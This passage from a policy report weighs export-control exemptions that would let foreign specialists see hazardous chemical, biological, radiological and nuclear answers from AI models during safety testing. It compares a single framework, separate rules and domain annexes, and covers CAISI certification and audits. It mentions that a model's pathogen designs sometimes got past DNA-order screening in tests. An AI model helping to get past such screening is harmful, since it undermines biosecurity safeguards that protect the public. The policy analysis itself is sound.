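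BIS can also withdraw an exception. Holland & Knight note that the November rule removed two licence exceptions and a scheme for pre-approved data centres. A laboratory that built its evaluation teams around a testing exception would risk losing that exception too.

Congress could give more lasting protection. It could cover all four domains in one statute, amend the Atomic Energy Act if it wanted to include Restricted Data, and prevent the agencies from withdrawing the exemption on their own. But a statute is the slowest route, and any bill still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

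Congress could also decide who has the authority to approve tests. In December testimony, Pannu (2025) recommended that Congress authorise CAISI to define the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose risks to society. That recommendation is about models, not exports, but a testing exemption would similarly need an office with the legal power to decide which tests qualify.

### The cybersecurity exception

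The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same tools. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* recounts that industry heavily criticized an earlier attempt to control these tools because it could have interfered with legitimate security work. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on changes in 2017, and BIS put them into effect through an interim rule in October 2021. After public comments, BIS revised the rule in *Information Security Controls* (2022), more than four years after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the changes.

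BIS protected security researchers in two ways. It added a note to the relevant control entry excluding know-how for developing intrusion software when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", both of which the EAR define. It also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which permits other sharing of listed cybersecurity items.

ACE has few restrictions based on nationality. Under the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, an American company can share these items with a Chinese citizen on its staff in California, unless she is acting for a government. ACE doesn't allow deemed exports to nationals of a few countries, such as Iran and Cuba. It also doesn't cover exports to many foreign governments, including their research institutes and anyone acting for them, or to most private users located in countries such as China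 and Russia. There are exceptions for banks, insurers and hospitals, and for disclosing vulnerabilities to private users.

BIS would be unwise to remove weapons test material from control altogether, as it did for vulnerability disclosure. A report of a software flaw becomes less dangerous as users install the manufacturer's repair. But if a test report contains a method for producing a pathogen, that method will still work after the developer stops its model giving it out. A licence exception with conditions on who sees the material would be safer.

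ACE contains one useful idea for defining a genuine test. An exporter can't use ACE if she knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. An investigator can check whether the owner gave permission much more easily than whether a hacker's intentions were good. An AI testing rule could similarly depend on whether the model's developer commissioned the test.

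ACE also shows the risk of making an exemption too complex. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and says this limits its use to a narrow subset of exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later published at least 30 questions about the cybersecurity rules. One was whether the provision for vulnerability disclosure allowed a company to supply tools to a private customer in a restricted country to improve the customer's security. Much the same question would arise if an AI company showed a foreign client what its model could do and called the demonstration a safety evaluation.

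### Technical standards and the AUKUS exemption

In 2020 BIS let American companies share some technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company it had blacklisted, so that the American companies could help write international technical standards. It extended this permission to other blacklisted organisations in 2022. The permission covered only less sensitive technology and some encryption, and only if the participants intended the standard to be published.

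BIS's exemption for standards work shows that it will permit sharing for a defined activity even when it distrusts the recipient. But the planned publication of the standard is a check, because anyone can read it and see what the meetings were for. AI safety tests for weapons risks have to stay confidential, so an exemption for them would need another check, such as records and audits.

The ITAR exemption for Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, is based on trusted countries and organisations. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that made the exemption depend on the partners having export controls comparable to America's. Since the exemption took effect in September 2024, approved users in the three countries have been able to exchange most military technology without a licence. They still need one for a list of excluded technologies, which includes the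 information about biological agents that Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned about.

A testing exemption would have to permit some of what the AUKUS exemption withholds, so adding evaluators to the list of approved users wouldn't help. Drafters could still borrow the AUKUS method of approving both the sending and receiving organisations before any transfer, but they would need to make sure the approval covered specialists on short contracts. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, had an exemption that missed them. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in a top tier of countries from the deemed export controls on model weights. An outside virologist whom a laboratory hired for three weeks wouldn't have qualified.

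### What counts as a genuine test?

An exemption that depended only on the tester's stated purpose would be easy to abuse, since anyone using a model to design a weapon could claim to be testing the model. A safer rule would depend on facts that someone can check. Before the test, the developer could sign a protocol that names the model, the capability under test, the people who will see the answers and what will happen to the answers. Sharing outside the protocol would need an ordinary licence.

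The protocol could also limit how far the testers go. Someone developing a weapon has to keep correcting a method until it works, while a tester can often stop after seeing that the model can help. A rule could require testers to stop at that point unless the protocol explains why they need to continue. Stopping early would make some tests less informative, because a model may manage each step of a long task but fail to connect them. Drafters could therefore allow longer tests under tighter security.

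An exemption for information also needn't cover samples or equipment. Excluding them would keep most physical weapons work outside the exemption while limiting testing only slightly. For instance, the randomised trial with beginners in Boston used a harmless virus.

Ordinary commercial sharing is harder to exclude, because evaluators are often businesses too. Deloitte presumably expects to be paid for testing a model, so a ban on payment would make no sense. Who pays whom is a better guide. In a normal test, the developer pays the evaluator. If a foreign drug company pays the developer and keeps the answers for its own research, the transaction is a sale, whatever the contract calls it. The rule could also limit recipients to using the material to measure dangerous capabilities or build safeguards. The exemption would then not cover tests of how useful a model is to chemists, even if those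 tests ran on the same software as the safety tests.

OpenAI's phrase "other safety work" is broad enough to blur this line, because a developer could describe almost any improvement to its model as safety work. Some of that work does belong in the exemption, and Bloomfield and colleagues rightly include building safeguards. A workable limit would be to cover only safeguards built in response to a finding from a qualifying test.

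Requiring the developer's permission would exclude independent researchers whom the developer would rather not invite, some of whom find weaknesses that the company missed. A government body could approve their protocols instead, which would also help people who test openly downloadable models from developers that don't cooperate.

The exemption would leave the existing rules on weapons end uses in place. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* notes that BIS can impose a licence requirement under those rules orally as well as in writing. If BIS learned that someone was using a supposed test as cover for weapons work, it could therefore require a licence the same day.

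### Who would check the testers?

CAISI is the obvious candidate to review test protocols, because it already evaluates frontier models. Hoefer notes that CAISI has examined what models can do without their safeguards, and doubts whether the agencies making export decisions have the technical capacity to judge such risks. Lehane wants CAISI to be the developers' single "front door" to the federal government and to coordinate red-teaming between agencies. He doesn't connect this to his export request, but CAISI could certify that a protocol describes a genuine test, and BIS and DDTC could make that certificate a condition of their exemptions.

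CAISI would need help outside its own expertise, particularly with nuclear tests, for which NNSA has the specialists. CSIS suggest that an interagency taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), should support CAISI's evaluations of biological models. The taskforce could also help CAISI review protocols. CSIS also warn that the administration has proposed budget cuts that threaten CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had too few staff to review protocols promptly, laboratories would face delays waiting for its approval instead of for an export licence.

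CAISI shouldn't be the only check, because it relies on developers to volunteer their models and might hesitate to refuse a developer. BIS and DDTC could continue to audit compliance, since they have enforcement powers and depend less on the companies' goodwill.

The auditors would need a set of controls to inspect. Just Security describes a technology control plan for AI laboratories that includes comprehensive logs of how staff use internal models, staff screening, digital and physical security, training and regular audits. It also argues that the government should expect more of companies where the technology is most sensitive. Under an exemption, a laboratory might let approved staff use a secure system to read an answer about growing a listed pathogen, but show them a complete method for making a nerve agent only in a monitored room.

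Bloomfield and colleagues want laboratories to retain evaluation records for government review, and exporters generally have to keep export records for five years. If every laboratory stored its models' most dangerous answers for that long, thieves would have several archives to target. Laboratories could instead keep a full log of who saw which answer and when, and delete the hazardous text once they had fixed the model and an auditor had checked a sample.

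If an auditor needed to keep the text, a government facility could hold it. Developers would then want assurance that nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. Lehane asks for sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI to be exempt from such requests, but records that an export rule required companies to hand over might not count as voluntarily shared.

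## Should one framework cover all four domains?

The agencies should use one application and vetting process for all four domains but set different limits for each. A single exemption with one set of conditions would be shorter, but conditions that suit biology don't suit nuclear weapons. Separate rules would fit each domain better, but applicants would have to apply repeatedly and might wait years for the rules on the last domain.

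### Arguments for a single framework

Bloomfield and colleagues give three reasons for covering the four domains together. Developers usually test for all four at the same time, a comprehensive approach would make the law clearer for the whole industry, and the agencies wouldn't have to make piecemeal fixes later if another risk became as urgent as the biological one. Lehane asks for the same scope without giving reasons.

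The timing argument is stronger for biology and chemistry, which share thresholds and sometimes testers, than for radiological and nuclear risks. Suppose a laboratory needs one permission for its virologist and another for its chemist, and the chemist's takes a month longer. The laboratory has to delay the release or go ahead without the chemist. A single exemption from BIS and DDTC would solve this. But if that exemption also needed the Energy Department's agreement, the virologist and the chemist might both have to wait for the nuclear engineer's permission. Shared deadlines are therefore a good reason to combine the domains that the same agencies control, but not all four.

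The final report is a better reason for joint rules, although neither proposal mentions it. The executive who decides whether to release the model has to weigh the findings on every domain, and she may be a foreign person. If she is, the laboratory has to find permission to share the findings with her under each separate set of rules. It can often avoid this by giving her only scores and conclusions, which are mostly uncontrolled, but that won't help if two specialists disagree about how dangerous an answer is and she wants to see why.

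Clear rules matter most to companies without export lawyers. Zhang and Henderson argue that private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large laboratories, but smaller developers will need a clear process for government safety evaluations as their models approach nuclear secrets. But a broad exemption could mislead them. If BIS and DDTC issued a "CBRN testing exemption", a start-up might reasonably assume that it covered a model's answer about uranium enrichment. It wouldn't, because the Energy Department controls that know-how. The exemption would have to list prominently what it left out. Separate rules could be just as clear if the agencies published them in one place.

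The worry about piecemeal fixes is reasonable, because one new model could make another domain urgent within months, while BIS took more than four years to turn an international agreement on cybersecurity tools into a final rule. Extending an existing exception should be quicker than creating one, though, and BIS can put a rule into effect before the public has commented. Mayer Brown points out that BIS also has a holding category for items that raise new concerns, which it could use for AI models once it knew which technical features concerned it. But that category is for adding controls, and BIS has no equally obvious way to add permissions quickly.

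A biology-only exemption might also discourage tests in the domains it left out. Nobody appears to have made this argument in public, but it follows from Anthropic's joint thresholds. Once biological evidence had put a model over one of them, the company would apply its safeguards regardless of a chemical test's result. If the chemical test needed a licence and the biological one didn't, the company could easily drop the chemical test.

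A biology-only exemption would probably give developers a real incentive to skip chemical tests but only a weak one to skip nuclear tests, which depend much more on NNSA than on export licences. The exemption wouldn't make chemical tests any harder than they are today, though, and state law gives developers a separate reason to examine chemical risks. Anthropic already went without dedicated chemical red-teaming for Claude Opus 5, although nothing suggests that export rules were the reason.

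### Arguments for separate rules

Nobody seems to have argued publicly for separate testing exemptions, so the case for them has to rest on the law and on writing about related subjects.

Only Congress could write a single exemption covering all four domains, because BIS, DDTC and the Energy Department work under different statutes and none of them can waive another's rules. BIS and DDTC could publish matching exemptions on the same day, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, and a laboratory might hardly notice that it was using two. But an export exemption can't give foreign testers access to Restricted Data.

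Coordination also takes time. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes how rounds of requests and referrals between departments may delay an ordinary licence. A rule for four kinds of weapon would give those departments more to disagree about.

Even if a leak would do more harm in some domains than in others, the danger varies at least as much within a domain as between domains. Biology, for example, includes both a design task based on a harmless virus and a method for modifying a pathogen. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data alone into tiers of risk, with tighter access controls for the higher tiers. Just Security's call for stricter compliance where technology is most sensitive therefore doesn't clearly support separate rules for each domain.

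A tiered rule could cover all four domains, but its drafters would have to decide which chemical and biological answers are equally dangerous, and specialists have no agreed scale for that. Separate rules avoid the comparison because each agency judges only its own field.

Just Security also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models already offer the same capability. According to National Law Review, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If a downloadable model gives the same answer about a pathogen, withholding the American model's answer from a British virologist protects very little. But an overall comparison doesn't show that the Chinese model is as capable on weapons. Even if it were, the government would probably refuse to relax the rules for nuclear weapon designs.

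The supply of experts also differs across the domains. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign, so a biological exemption would help laboratories use specialists they already want. The people best able to judge an answer about nuclear weapons have security clearances, and an export exemption would give laboratories access to few of them. An exemption would therefore help most in biology. A nuclear provision that few people use would do little harm once it exists, but a joint rule would do harm if arguments over the nuclear provision delayed the biological one.

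This is the practical case for doing biology first. In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* made a similar case about models that anyone can download. The federal government had little time to form a policy, so the center urged it to deal at least with the most catastrophic risks, such as models that substantially help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. BIS has also acted on biotechnology alone. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks* describes a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, two months before the comment deadline.

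Both examples concern restrictions, and it may be easier to quickly restrict one thing than to permit one. There is also no evidence that the wide scope of the 2025 requests has delayed an answer. A biological rule can't be entirely self-contained, because ricin is also covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention and pathogens modified as weapons fall under DDTC's jurisdiction.

A broad exemption might also subject all four domains to the strictest conditions that any one of them needs. This is an inference from the rules, and neither proposal discusses it. Officials negotiating one text for four kinds of weapon would have to consider the risk of leaking an answer about nuclear weapons, so they might insist on security clearances, a short list of countries or a ban on outside contractors. A laboratory would then have to meet those conditions to show a virologist an answer about ricin.

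One rule can treat different cases differently. The November 2026 chip rule does so, according to Holland & Knight. It restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, and it has one licence requirement for chips going to five named countries and another for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. BIS could similarly set different limits for each domain within one testing exemption, but that would be close to a common procedure with annexes.

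### Could testers manage without an exemption?

Without any new rule, a laboratory could let only Americans and green-card holders handle controlled material. Fewer people would then have access to the most hazardous text. For Restricted Data, the law already requires something close to this, plus a clearance. The laboratory could still show foreign specialists the scores, and apply for licences for the few it couldn't replace.

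In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warns that controlling model weights by nationality might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. Restricting test answers to Americans could likewise exclude the engineer who builds the safeguard, if that engineer is Canadian. American-only teams seem a reasonable default for nuclear weapons tests but a poor one for biology. For chemistry, the choice depends on how many American specialists are available, and neither proposal gives a figure.

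The government could also run the sensitive tests itself. CSIS wants CAISI to evaluate AI tools for biological design with help from the international network of AI safety institutes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the administration's plan for CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build evaluations together. The voluntary scheme the White House announced in June 2026 could supply the models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains that the scheme allows up to 30 days of government review before release, though mainly of cyber capabilities. American agencies can also share controlled information with allied governments more freely than companies can.

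But the developer needs the findings to fix its model, and some of the engineers who would use them are foreign, so the deemed export problem arises again at the end of the test. Capacity is also a problem. Lehane's letter describes a growing shortage of AI processors in the government's classified computing systems and proposes that private companies help build classified data centres. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that proposal, but such a shortage would slow nuclear tests in particular.

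The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, suggests a mix of private and government testing for biology. The government would define safety outcomes and license private technical auditors, who would use those outcomes to enforce safeguards on advanced models. Licensed auditors could also be natural candidates for an export exemption. But a licence to audit biological safeguards wouldn't show that an auditor could judge a model's answer to a nuclear question, so other domains would need their own qualifications.

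Some writers think export law is the wrong tool altogether. Just Security calls the rules "ill-suited" to systems that produce unlimited answers for possibly anonymous users, because the rules were written for fixed information passing between known parties. Hoefer makes a similar objection to applying them to a service people can use continuously from anywhere. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* blames the deemed export rule for the complete shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

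These objections are strong for public chatbots but weak for tests, because a laboratory that shows a transcript to three evaluators is passing specific information to known people and can check their passports first. Nationality checks may be spreading to ordinary users as well, since HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data.

Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information can work at all once models can reassemble it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon than on information. This idea is most convincing for nuclear and radiological weapons, where governments can guard the material. It is less reassuring for biology, where one of the main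 later controls is screening DNA orders, and Opus 5's designs sometimes got past that screening in tests.

Meanwhile, laboratories still have to obey the export rules. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process for controlling advanced models. Such a statute could also cover testing, but it would come too late for a laboratory with a test next month.

### Three evaluators and four domains

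Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco tests an unreleased model in all four domains with an American, a British and an Indian evaluator. The British and Indian evaluators have work visas and have never held another nationality. None of the evaluators has a security clearance. The controlled answers are correct and unpublished, so no exclusion applies.

India is a useful example because it joined the Australia Group in 2018 but remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under existing rules, the laboratory can treat its two foreign evaluators alike for most of the test. It can show either evaluator answers about most listed pathogens and precursors without a licence, but it needs permission to show either of them answers about ricin, nerve agents, uranium enrichment or pathogens modified as weapons.

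The rules for the two evaluators differ only for less sensitive nuclear know-how. The British evaluator can usually read about dual-use nuclear equipment without a licence, and about civilian reactors under the Energy Department's general authorisation. To share the same information with the Indian evaluator, the laboratory needs a BIS licence for the equipment know-how, unless a licence exception applies, and a specific authorisation for the reactor know-how.

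The table compares the three designs, assuming that BIS and DDTC have fully adopted each one and that the Energy Department has left its own limits unchanged. The single framework has one country list, limited to members of both supplier groups. The other designs use the Australia Group for biology and chemistry and the existing nuclear lists for nuclear answers. The American needs no export approval under any of the three designs.

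| Domain | Single framework | Separate rules | Common procedure with domain annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The American and the Briton see everything. The Indian sees most listed pathogens, as now. BIS and DDTC approve the laboratory once. Showing the Indian ricin or weapons-modified pathogens without a licence remains forbidden. | All three see everything. BIS and DDTC approve the laboratory under a biological rule. Sharing outside the test remains forbidden. | All three see everything, within the biological annex's security limits. CAISI certifies the laboratory, and BIS and DDTC accept this. Sharing outside the annex remains forbidden. |
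| Chemical | The American and the Briton see everything. The Indian sees most precursors, as now. The same approval applies. Showing the Indian nerve agents without DDTC's authorisation remains forbidden. | All three see everything. BIS and DDTC approve the laboratory again, under a chemical rule. Sharing outside the test remains forbidden. | All three see everything, within the chemical annex's security limits. The same certification applies. Sharing outside the annex remains forbidden. |
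| Radiological | All three see unclassified dispersal know-how, usually with no approval. Classified threat information remains forbidden. | The same. | The same, and an annex could confirm it. |
| Nuclear | All three see dual-use equipment know-how, the Indian with a BIS licence. The Energy Department approves enrichment know-how for each foreigner. Restricted Data remains forbidden to all three. | The same access, with a separate application to each agency. Restricted Data remains forbidden to all three. | The same access. CAISI forwards the application, but BIS and the Energy Department still decide. Restricted Data remains forbidden to all three. |

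Under the single framework, the Indian evaluator gets nothing new in biology or chemistry because India is outside a group that deals with nuclear exports. If the drafters instead used the Australia Group's members for every domain, BIS would release nuclear equipment know-how to her because India belongs to a group that deals with pathogens and chemicals, so neither membership list suits both fields.

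An exemption could avoid the problem by naming approved organisations instead of countries, as Commerce did in its second letter to Anthropic. The sentence Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from that letter doesn't single out any nationality. Under such an exemption, the British and Indian evaluators would have the same access if an approved organisation employed them. But the letter was about using a model, and DDTC might not want to ignore nationality when the subject is a nerve agent.

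In the nuclear row, the three designs give almost the same access because BIS and DDTC control little of what matters for nuclear testing. This supports the argument from different statutes, but it also means nuclear testers would lose little if the agencies dealt with biology and chemistry first. Radiological testing needs only a short piece of guidance, not an exemption.

Most of the practical benefit is therefore in biology and chemistry, where the case for acting jointly is strong. The same two agencies control both fields, and the same supplier group covers them. Separate rules look as good as annexes in the table only because it compares them with every rule already in place. If the chemical rule came two years after the biological one, then for those two years the laboratory could show its foreign evaluators weapons-modified pathogens under an exemption but would still have to apply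 for permission to show them nerve agents.

### What annexes solve and what they leave

Annexes let each domain have its own country list and security conditions, so a biologist wouldn't need a nuclear clearance and the Indian evaluator wouldn't lose access because of a nuclear group. The agencies could open the biological and chemical annexes first. The nuclear annex could begin as a page telling laboratories to contact NNSA and the Energy Department. If another risk became urgent, officials would have to write new limits, but they would already have a system for vetting, records and audits. This provides much of what Bloomfield and colleagues want from a comprehensive approach without delaying the biological annex.

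The agencies would still conflict over vetting, because each would have to rely on another body's judgement about who can be trusted. They also count nationality differently, since State includes citizenships that a person has given up. A single nationality test for evaluators would simplify vetting, but State would have to relax its rule or the other two agencies would have to tighten theirs. If every agency insisted on repeating the vetting, the laboratory would submit one form but still wait for three reviews.

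Some answers could also fall under more than one annex. Ricin, for example, is both a biological toxin and a scheduled chemical, and some advice on spreading a harmful substance would apply to several domains. The laboratory needs to know which annex governs an answer before showing it to a foreign national. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter annex, although this brings back a little of the problem with broad exemptions. An American team member could also sort doubtful answers first, which is manageable for a few dozen but slow for thousands.

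The agencies could find out how serious these problems are by trying the procedure on biology and chemistry for a fixed period. Lehane's letter recommends this approach for federal AI rules in general, with pilots to test methods before officials write them into regulations, followed by periodic reviews and expiry dates. A pilot would produce figures that both 2025 proposals lack, such as how many answers needed permission, how long vetting took and how often a foreign specialist changed a test's conclusion. It could also show whether the agencies accept one another's vetting before anyone asks them to do so for nuclear know-how.
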